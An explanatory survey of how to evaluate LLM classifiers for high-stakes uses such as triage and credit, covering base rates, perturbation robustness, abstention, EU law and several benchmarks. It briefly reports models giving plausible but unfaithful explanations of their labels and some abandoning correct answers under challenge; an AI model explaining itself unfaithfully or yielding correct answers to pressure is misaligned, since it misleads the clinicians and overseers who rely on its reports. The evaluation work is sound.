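# Evaluating LLM classifiers for high-stakes decisions: robustness, abstention and faithful explanations

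## LLM classifiers, high-stakes decisions and the limits of accuracy

A classifier is a system that assigns each case one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, and a hospital triage system may have five, from "immediate" down to "non-urgent". An LLM classifier uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because that text covers most subjects people write about, a single LLM can classify patients' messages, loan applications or legal citations with little or no training on the particular task.

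In a high-stakes setting, a wrong label can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights. Evaluators usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its labels that are right. Accuracy does not measure whether the label stays the same when irrelevant details of the case change (robustness), whether the classifier declines to label the cases it would get wrong (abstention), or whether its explanation reflects what determined the label (faithfulness).

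### Four ways to build an LLM classifier

The simplest way to classify with an LLM is to ask for the label in writing. A developer writes a prompt with the case, the list of labels and an instruction to pick one, and a program then parses the reply to extract the label. Parsing can fail. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) sorted the failures in 5,400 classifications of election misinformation. Prompts that included a few worked examples, which many practitioners recommend, produced 38 times more failures than prompts without any, and 70.8% of the failures came from simple parsing problems. Developers can prevent most of these failures with constrained decoding, which blocks any output that would break the required format. Constrained decoding guarantees only that the answer is well-formed. It does not supply a meaningful probability for that answer, as Rafe and Das (2026) point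 out in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*.

Another way is to skip the writing and read the model's token probabilities. Before an LLM writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The developer gives each option a key, say "A" and "B", looks up the probability of each key, and divides by their sum:

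p(option k) = P(key k) / [P(key 1) + … + P(key K)]

If the model puts 0.42 on "A", 0.18 on "B" and the remaining 0.40 on other tokens, renormalizing over the two options gives 0.70 and 0.30. The result depends on how the developer phrases the options. When the keys are full words, "urgent" and "immediate" may express the same answer and split its probability, a weakness that Rafe and Das trace to work from 2021.

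To fine-tune a classifier, a developer takes a pretrained model, adds an output layer with one score per label, and continues training on examples that people have already labelled. Rafe and Das describe this as still a standard choice when labelled examples are available. A conventional fine-tuned classifier can only assign the labels it was trained on, so a hospital that adds a sixth triage level has to retrain it.

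Decision models are the newest of the four. TypeSafe AI, a company founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released the first one, Jev, on 14 September 2026 and named the class "System One" models, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) compares Jev to a function call in ordinary software. The caller sends a state, meaning the facts of the case as text or structured data, and one or more typed questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three question types. Choice selects from a list of options, Score places the state on an ordered rubric, and Noul returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. The caller also supplies a sentence for each option describing when it applies. The model computes one probability per option in a single pass through the network, without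 generating text. A triage question might return "emergency" 0.81, "same day" 0.15, "routine" 0.04.

*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for these models, gives a formal definition. The input is x = (s, q, C), where s is the state, q the question and C = {c₁, …, c_K} the permitted outcomes, and the model returns a probability distribution p(c_k | x) over C. The definition doesn't specify how the model produces this distribution. It may come from an output layer built for the purpose or from an ordinary LLM's token scores, so there may be little difference between using a decision model and reading an LLM's token probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also defines the class by its main interface, and adds that a model with badly calibrated probabilities still belongs to it.

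The vendor's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate", as Almeida put it, is true in the sense that Jev cannot return an answer outside the declared list. It can still return the wrong answer from that list. Almeida also described the probabilities as calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers turn out to be right. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) notes that probabilities can sum to 1 without being calibrated, so evaluators have to test calibration separately.

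The class spread within weeks. By October 2026, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) had compared fourteen systems: Jev, a rival hosted service called OpenAI Decisions, ten models with downloadable weights, and two recipes that put the same interface on an unmodified language model. Price explains some of the appeal. Running all 65,228 test records cost $8.79 on Jev and $18.69 on OpenAI Decisions, against $642 on the text-generating GPT-6.1. At these prices, a developer can afford to have a model decide at every branch of a program, and Rafe and Das cite an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that already call Jev. They are concerned with what they call the automated decision gate, where the program acts on the model's answer without a person seeing it first.

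TypeSafe AI advises users to keep each question narrow enough for a knowledgeable person to judge in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. Triage weighs several factors, so a clinic following this advice would ask separately about breathing, pain and bleeding, then write its own rule for turning the answers into a triage level. An evaluator should test that rule as well as the separate answers, because the rule determines the level each patient is assigned.

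### The confusion matrix and the base rate

However a developer builds the classifier, evaluation usually starts by comparing its labels with the correct ones on a set of test cases. With two labels, positive and negative, each case has one of four possible results, and a confusion matrix counts the cases in each. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are truly positive, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the positives and 95% of the negatives.

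| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled positive | 95 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 590 |
| Labelled negative | 5 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Evaluators calculate several different rates from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the classifier finds: 95 / 100 = 95%.
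- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it labels negative: 9,405 / 9,900 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of its positive labels that are right: 95 / 590 ≈ 16%.
- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (95 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 95%.

So about five in every six alarms are false, although the classifier is right 95% of the time on both positives and negatives. Negatives outnumber positives by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate on the negatives produces more false alarms than there are positives. A program that always answers "no" would be 99% accurate, four points better than the classifier, without identifying any positives.

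The share of cases that are truly positive is the base rate. If π stands for the base rate, then

precision = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has 95% precision when 50% of cases are positive, 68% when 10% are, 16% when 1% are and about 2% when 0.1% are. Developers often test on sets with roughly equal numbers of each label. This classifier would have 95% precision on such a set, but 16% in a clinic where 1% of messages are emergencies. To reach 50% precision in that clinic, it would need a specificity of about 99%.

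Whether 16% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed positive does as much harm as c false alarms, the classifier in the table does as much harm as 5c + 495 false alarms, and the program that always answers "no" does as much as 100c. The classifier is the better choice once c exceeds about 5.2. That condition is easy to meet in emergency triage, where a miss may kill someone and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. It is less obviously met when each false alarm is an accusation of fraud. Accuracy obscures the choice of c by counting both kinds of mistake equally.

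With more than two labels, the confusion matrix has a row and a column for each label, and sensitivity and precision are calculated separately for each one. A five-level triage system could perform well on average while sending a third of the patients who need immediate care to the waiting room.

### Robustness, abstention and faithfulness

Even a full confusion matrix records only which label the classifier returned for one particular wording of each test case. A clinic might use a classifier to sort patients' messages into "emergency", "same day" and "routine". A 58-year-old man writes that he has had a tight pressure across his chest for forty minutes, that it has spread to his left arm, and that he is sweating. He also mentions that he takes blood pressure tablets. The classifier returns the right label, "emergency", and the matrix counts one more correct answer.

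A tester then retypes the man's message without capital letters, with two misspellings and an apology for bothering the staff, and the label drops to "same day". This is a failure of robustness, because the label should stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Testers call a deliberate change of this kind a perturbation, and the flip rate is the share of cases whose label changes under it. If 40 of 500 messages change label, the flip rate is 8%. It takes clinical knowledge to say which edits should not matter. If the man had written that the pain lasted two seconds after he lifted a box, for example, a different label might well be correct.

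Labels can also change when the input is identical. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a rerun of Jev after five days gave the same decision on 96.3% of 2,783 states, so roughly a hundred decisions differed. A tester who does not know this background rate may blame the misspellings for changes they did not cause.

Suppose next that the man's message is cut off and the clinic receives only "I have had this for forty minutes and". Nothing in it supports any of the three labels. The classifier should abstain, which means giving no label and passing the case on, usually to a person. Instead it returns "routine" with a confidence score of 0.96. A confidence score is a number attached to a label and used to decide whether to accept it. In the decision gates that Rafe and Das study, the program accepts the top option when its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise escalates to a person or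 a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.90, this message goes through as "routine" and no nurse reads it. Abstention therefore works only if scores tend to be lower on the cases the classifier gets wrong. Abstaining also leaves cases unlabelled, so a classifier that abstains on everything makes no mistakes but is useless.

The failure of faithfulness is harder to notice because it can occur on the original, correctly labelled message. When asked for its reasons, the LLM writes that it chose "emergency" because of chest pressure spreading to the arm, with sweating, and a cardiologist would agree. But when a tester deletes all three symptoms, the label stays at "emergency". When the tester restores them and deletes the mention of blood pressure tablets, the label changes to "routine". The label depended on the tablets, which the explanation left out. An LLM's stated reasons for its own label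 are called a self-explanation. This one is plausible, because it convinces a reader, but it is not faithful, because it does not reflect what determined the label. If the next patient has the same symptoms but takes no tablets, the LLM may label that message "routine", and the explanation would not have warned a nurse of this.

Decision models raise the problem in another form because they return no reasons to check. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of Jev-style models, observes that bare numbers are easy to over-trust for that reason. However, the models' fixed list of probabilities suits methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which vary parts of the input many times and estimate how much each part changes the output. The resulting explanation comes from a second procedure, and its faithfulness needs testing too.

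None of the three properties can replace accuracy. A program that labels every message "emergency" has a flip rate of zero, and the explanation "this program always answers emergency" is perfectly faithful.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and systems for emergency patient triage. For such systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, but the article sets no figures and specifies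 no metric. Whether a provider could declare the 95% accuracy from the example above and omit the 16% precision would depend on how "relevant" is interpreted.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article does not require the system to abstain, but an overseer with thousands of labels to check can hardly catch the wrong ones unless something flags them, and abstention is one way to do that.

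Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were running late. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

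The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision from the organisation using the system. It is uncertain how far people can rely on this right before December 2027, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk, and its exemption for older systems covers the Act in general. An organisation could use either point to argue that it does not have to give an explanation.

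Data protection law is clearer for now. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, while the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

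The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement. It also held that the company had to explain any gap between the actual profiling and the result it had communicated. Trade secrets may limit what a company discloses, but they do not justify withholding everything.

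The case concerned a credit score, not an LLM, but the requirement applies to any automated decision within the GDPR's scope. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, and an LLM's self-explanation can be concise and intelligible enough for the Court without being faithful. The judgment prescribes no test for faithfulness, but it suggests that a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation uses a counterfactual, a version of the case with some facts changed. Unlike a self-explanation, it can be checked by running the system on the changed case.

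## Measuring whether irrelevant changes alter the label

Running a system on a changed case is also how evaluators test robustness, except that here the change should leave the label as it was. A robustness test has four steps:

1. Choose perturbations that keep the correct label, such as misspellings in a patient's message.
2. Check on a sample of cases that the correct label really does stay the same.
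3. Run the classifier on the original and the changed version of every case, with all other settings fixed.
4. Compare the two labels for each case and count how many differ.

### Kinds of perturbation

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from Meta, sorts perturbations into four groups by how they change the prompt. The table applies each group to the chest-pain message from the previous section.

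| Kind of change | What the tester does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and spacing | Misspells, splits or joins words, or adds spaces | "tihgt pres sure across my chest" |
| Padding | Puts meaningless characters before and after the text | Five quotation marks at each end |
| Added context | Adds a role, an emotional phrase or an explanation | "You are an experienced nurse." |
| Rewording | Expresses the same thing in other words | "My chest feels squeezed" |

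A tester can reword either the case or the instruction. The developer writes the instruction and can freeze it before launch, so sensitivity to its wording mainly causes trouble when someone edits the prompt or when two teams phrase the same policy differently. Patients write the cases, so the developer can't control how they are worded.

Tran (2026) offers a longer catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families in *perturber*, a software tool from IBM Research. Some are invisible to a reader but change the model's tokens, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Tran wants studies that report results for "typos" to use the same typos, which they may not do at present. The default setting in Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is probably more than most patients make. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and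 Qwen3 32B kept falling as they added typos, so a flip rate for "typos" means little unless the evaluator also reports how many there were.

### Checking that the correct label stays the same

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as harmless if the original answer is still correct and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 pairs of original and changed questions, using the four perturbations most likely to damage meaning: typos, deleted common words, split words and joined words. It found five failures, a pass rate of about 99.8%. Three human annotators checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. The failures followed a pattern in which splitting "greater than" could break a comparison and deleting "of" or "to" could make a quantity ambiguous.

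The 99.8% figure comes from exam questions. A clinic cannot assume that its own perturbed messages would pass at the same rate, because the meaning of a patient's message depends heavily on small words and numbers ("no pain", "two hours", "5 mg").

Tran instead asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each changed text still meant the same as the original. Padding and formatting changes passed every time, while typos and other word-level changes passed 74% of the time. These rates are rough because they come from only six source texts. Whether the meaning stays the same also matters less to someone evaluating a classifier than whether the correct label does. Adding "please hurry, I'm frightened" to a message changes its meaning but need not change the triage level. An automated check can also be too lenient. Llama passed a change from "What is the capital of France" to a sentence beginning "Why did the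 capital of France".

A robustness test also needs some changes that should alter the label. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that check AI behaviour against a written policy, points out that a model which ignores the policy would look perfectly robust when the policy is reworded. In triage, the equivalent check is to remove the chest pain from the case and confirm that the label is no longer "emergency".

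### Flip rate and accuracy drop

Once the labels are in, an evaluator can report the flip rate, the share of cases whose label changed, alongside the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the changed versions

Only flips that cross between right and wrong affect accuracy, and they can cancel out. For N cases,

accuracy drop = [(right → wrong) − (wrong → right)] / N

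Suppose a classifier labels 500 messages, and a tester then adds typos to all of them.

| | Right after typos | Wrong after typos | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the original | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong on the original | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after, so the accuracy drop is zero. But 100 labels changed, a flip rate of 20%, assuming that the 50 messages in the "wrong, wrong" cell kept the same wrong label. For 50 patients, typos changed the right label to a wrong one.

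Tran found that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in a set of science questions changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

Another practical advantage of flip rate is that it requires no correct labels, so a clinic can measure it on thousands of messages that no clinician has reviewed. However, it doesn't distinguish improvements from mistakes. Huang and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* when they challenged the answers of eleven frontier models. Some models rechecked their work and corrected an error, while others gave up a correct answer. Where correct labels exist, evaluators should report the flips in each direction.

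The share of labels that change can be much larger than the drop in accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) put a false health claim, with a note that the evidence did not support it, before each of 300 texts: 100 biomedical research questions, 100 questions modelled on medical licensing exams and 100 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their labels, while Qwen's accuracy fell from 60% to 54% and GPT's from 66% to 58%.

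Zhao and Yang infer that GPT lost more correct answers, while Qwen more often swapped one wrong label for another. The totals fit that explanation, but they also fit Qwen turning more wrong answers into right ones. The difference between the two drops is also only six answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. The averages hide a larger difference between tasks, as Qwen lost 19 points on the vaccine tweets, lost 1 on the research questions and gained 2 on the exam questions. A milder perturbation, replacing medical terms with everyday ones, lowered the scores of the study's four models by only 1.4 points on average.

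In high-stakes settings, it also matters which label the cases move to. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators that decide whether to flag a text. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable texts and missed 6% of unacceptable ones. When the testers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. A triage classifier that shifted this way would send fewer patients to emergency care unnecessarily, but it would miss almost half of those who need it.

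One possible reason for such lopsided shifts is that random perturbations can push a model's internal scores in a consistent direction instead of scattering them evenly around the original value, as Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. When this happens, a developer can subtract a fixed correction from the scores without retraining the whole model. This recovered some accuracy in tests on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, but did not help on some tasks.

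### Splitting errors into difficulty and sensitivity

With many versions of each case, an evaluator can estimate how much of a classifier's unevenness comes from hard cases and how much from the way the prompt is written. In Brittlebench, Y is 1 if the model answers item D correctly under perturbation P, and 0 if it does not. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

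The first term is item difficulty, which measures how much the success rate varies between items. The second term is prompt sensitivity, the average variance within a single item. For an item with success rate r, that variance is r(1 − r). The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the sum of the two terms.

Two hypothetical classifiers each label four versions of four messages and get 12 of the 16 right, so both are 75% accurate. Classifier A is right on every version of three messages and wrong on every version of the fourth. Its success rates are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so item difficulty is 0.1875, prompt sensitivity is 0 and brittleness is 0%. Classifier B is right on three of the four versions of every message. All its success rates are 0.75, so item difficulty is 0, prompt sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and brittleness is 100%. A clinic using classifier A could learn which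 kind of message to send to a nurse, whereas classifier B might mislabel any message.

Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight Llama and Qwen models and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

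| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording the question | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The study reports that average performance fell by up to about 21%. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt, where accuracy roughly halved from 43.5% to 21.9%, a drop of 21.6 points. The commercial models lost much less performance than the others to padding, but about as much to typos and spacing changes. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these may not be its best results. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4, under three of the most damaging typo and spacing changes.

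Rewording did little harm to most of the models, but this result may understate the problem. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made them easier by standardising the language. Real users also write messages that are messy in several ways at once. When the researchers applied two perturbations in a row to Qwen3 8B, some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%.

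A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a swap between two closely matched models was enough to count as a change. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rankings before and after still had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.91, depending on the perturbation. Even so, a buyer who picks the top model on a clean benchmark may not get the one that does best on real messages.

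Prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so even a very accurate model can have a high score. If a classifier mislabels 1% of versions and the errors are scattered across the cases, its variance is small, but nearly all of it counts as prompt sensitivity. The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

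The main limitation of these results is that Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each item only once. They therefore could not separate random variation between runs of the same prompt from variation caused by changing the prompt, so their figures count both as prompt sensitivity. For this reason they describe the figures as upper bounds, and they assume that the random part is small.

### Separating random variation from sensitivity

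A model's label can change between runs even when nothing relevant in the input has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the model's majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from text generation, reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so order rather than chance may explain some of the reversals.

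Evaluators can account for this by measuring a baseline. Huang and Zhang compared each challenge to a model's answer with a matched run that left the challenge out. *Framing Matters* (2026) studied how the way a story is told affects decisions, and used the flip rate under simple rewording as its baseline. Telling the story in value-laden terms raised the flip rate 21 points above the baseline, but telling it more vividly did not raise it at all. Without a baseline, the vivid version would have looked as if it had an effect. However, a rewording baseline cannot separate random variation from sensitivity to wording.

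*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates them by repeating the identical prompt. It studies LLM judges, which are models that evaluate text written by other models. A judge picks its verdict from a fixed list, so it is an LLM classifier, and the method would work equally well for triage. The benchmark has 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 (250), picks the passage more relevant to a query from a pair (250), or picks the better of two responses (130).

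Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same thing. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement itself stays the same. The judge sees each instruction twice, and the researchers then calculate

effect = (agreement across the two wordings) − (agreement on the identical prompt)

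If a model gives the same verdict on 99% of identical prompts and on 93% of reworded ones, the effect of rewording is −0.06, a drop in agreement of six percentage points beyond what chance would produce.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI. All except Opus ran at temperature zero.

| Task | Models included | Average effect | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
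| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

The researchers chose 0.02 as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, but they chose it after seeing the first model's results. Their statistical test groups models by developer, because models from the same company share training data and methods and so are not independent evidence. If the test had treated all the models as independent, all four tasks would have passed the threshold.

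Much of the coherence effect comes from having five labels. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. Most of the disagreements were also by a single point. A five-level triage scale has more boundaries that a reworded prompt can push a case across, and moving one level can decide whether a patient waits. A two-label classifier is not necessarily safer, because its probability for "emergency" could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, and the test would not detect the drop.

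### Why JudgeSense sets aside inconsistent models

Subtracting the agreement on identical prompts creates a problem of its own. Suppose a model returns label k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two runs of the same prompt agree with probability Σp_k² for the first wording and Σq_k² for the second. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σp_k q_k. The expected effect is therefore

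Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

For a classifier with two labels, "emergency" and "routine", a rewording that moves the probability of "emergency" from 1 to 0 has an effect of −½(1 + 1) = −1. A rewording that moves it from 0.7 to 0.3 has an effect of −½(0.16 + 0.16) = −0.16. Both rewordings reverse the more likely label, but the effect is much smaller for the model that was already uncertain. Random variation makes a model look less sensitive to wording than it is.

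The formula also makes the effect negative whenever the two wordings give even slightly different probabilities. Showing that the effect differs from zero therefore proves very little, so the researchers compare it with 0.02 instead.

On the coherence task, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating across wordings for 62% of summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 67%. When the prompts were identical, DeepSeek gave the same rating only 67% of the time, while Llama always did. The effect of rewording is therefore −0.054 for DeepSeek and −0.332 for Llama, although DeepSeek's ratings were less stable than Llama's.

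Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by not interpreting results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%, which rules out 11 of the 98 model-task combinations. They acknowledge that this choice favours their largest finding. Including all the models changes the coherence effect from −0.181 to −0.158 but does not change the conclusions. For someone choosing a classifier, a model below 90% has not passed the test. Giving a different answer to a third of identical prompts is reason enough to keep a model out of a high-stakes setting, whatever its sensitivity to wording.

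The software that runs the model can also affect the result. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty, its agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the ratings had become less stable. Evaluators should therefore test a classifier in the software that will run it.

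### Why the first version of JudgeSense was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. That version's 75 items were hard-coded, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. Whenever the judge had to choose between two texts, the correct one came first, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly on those items.

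Another fault in the benchmark made it count consistent answers as flips. One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was correct, so a model that understood both questions had to give opposite answers. The fault was noticeable because almost every model had the same flip rate on pairs that included that instruction. A flip rate that hardly varies between very different models is a reason to suspect the test.

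The researchers found more faults while rebuilding the benchmark. At one point, the pair of instructions assigned to an item revealed the correct answer. The researchers now recommend checking how well simple rules, such as "always answer A" or "pick the longer text", score on a benchmark before using it to test models. In the new version, no independent person or model has yet confirmed that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement, so some of the measured effect could come from small differences in meaning.

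### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. If the correct answer is B and the model replies "the second option", a scoring program that accepts only "B" marks the reply wrong. A prompt that encourages longer replies would then seem to make the model less accurate.

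Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt. When they scored Gemma 2 9B by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another LLM read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was half a point. With this change in scoring, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models.

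This is strong evidence that some benchmark results exaggerated the problem. It is less reassuring about classifiers in use, which often rely on rigid scoring themselves. If a clinic's program reads the probabilities of "A" and "B", or searches the reply for a label, an error at that stage still gives the patient the wrong label. The parsing failures that Madhavan and colleagues counted in election misinformation were of this kind.

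Labels can also flip while accuracy stays stable, as in the table of 500 messages, and this seems to have happened here. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma 2's replies to 50 of the science questions under all 12 prompts. For 14% of the questions, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others, even though overall accuracy barely changed. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%.

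Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that using an LLM to score the answers still leaves the question of whether that LLM gives stable verdicts, which JudgeSense measures. They add that their judges choose from a few fixed answers and that their scoring program is strict, so the fault Hua and colleagues describe cannot inflate their results.

That last point goes too far, because JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other, so part of its apparent sensitivity came from formatting. JudgeSense acknowledges this and does not interpret that result. On the coherence task, however, where rewording had its largest effect, fewer than 1% of any model's replies were unreadable, so the scoring rule cannot explain that effect.

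## Robustness to how people write and to new populations

A typo should not change a triage level. Patients also differ in tone, sex, age, language and background, and it is harder to say which of these a classifier should ignore. One way to find out is to vary these details in a patient's text, show the versions to physicians as well as the classifier, and see whether the physicians' decisions change. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for triage with 6,232 scenarios, 7,356 annotations from ten physicians and about 226,000 model responses.

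### Comparing models with physicians

The scenarios are versions of 1,954 cases, which include patients' posts on a Reddit forum, cancer cases with a message from the patient, and exam questions. GPT-4o rewrote the cases in up to four ways:

- Gender swap: "52-year-old male" becomes "52-year-old female".
- Gender removal: "52-year-old male" becomes "52-year-old patient".
- Colourful tone: the patient uses words such as "really" and "very".
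- Uncertain tone: the patient hedges with "maybe" or "I think".

The tone changes apply only to the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages. Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should receive a resource such as a test or referral. Three physicians read each of about 2,450 scenarios, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original text counted as correct for every version.

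On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with the majority 90.5% of the time. Rewriting the texts in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. The physicians' score fell by about 5 points on the same rewritten texts, but part of that drop comes from the scoring. Each physician's own vote helps decide the correct answer for the original texts but not for the rewritten ones.

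The models recommended too little care in some cases and too much in others. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and the physicians wanted a visit and a test or referral. When a rewrite of the message said "some difficulty" and hedged the question at the end, four of the five models stopped recommending either. In another case, a rewrite made a patient with stomach pain sound less sure of the symptoms, and all five models began to recommend a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary. Overall, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse.

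### What the physician control rules out

A rewrite may accidentally change the clinical picture, which could change the right answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite, and recalculated each model's starting accuracy on those cases. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

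| | Average | Visit | Test or referral | Manage at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
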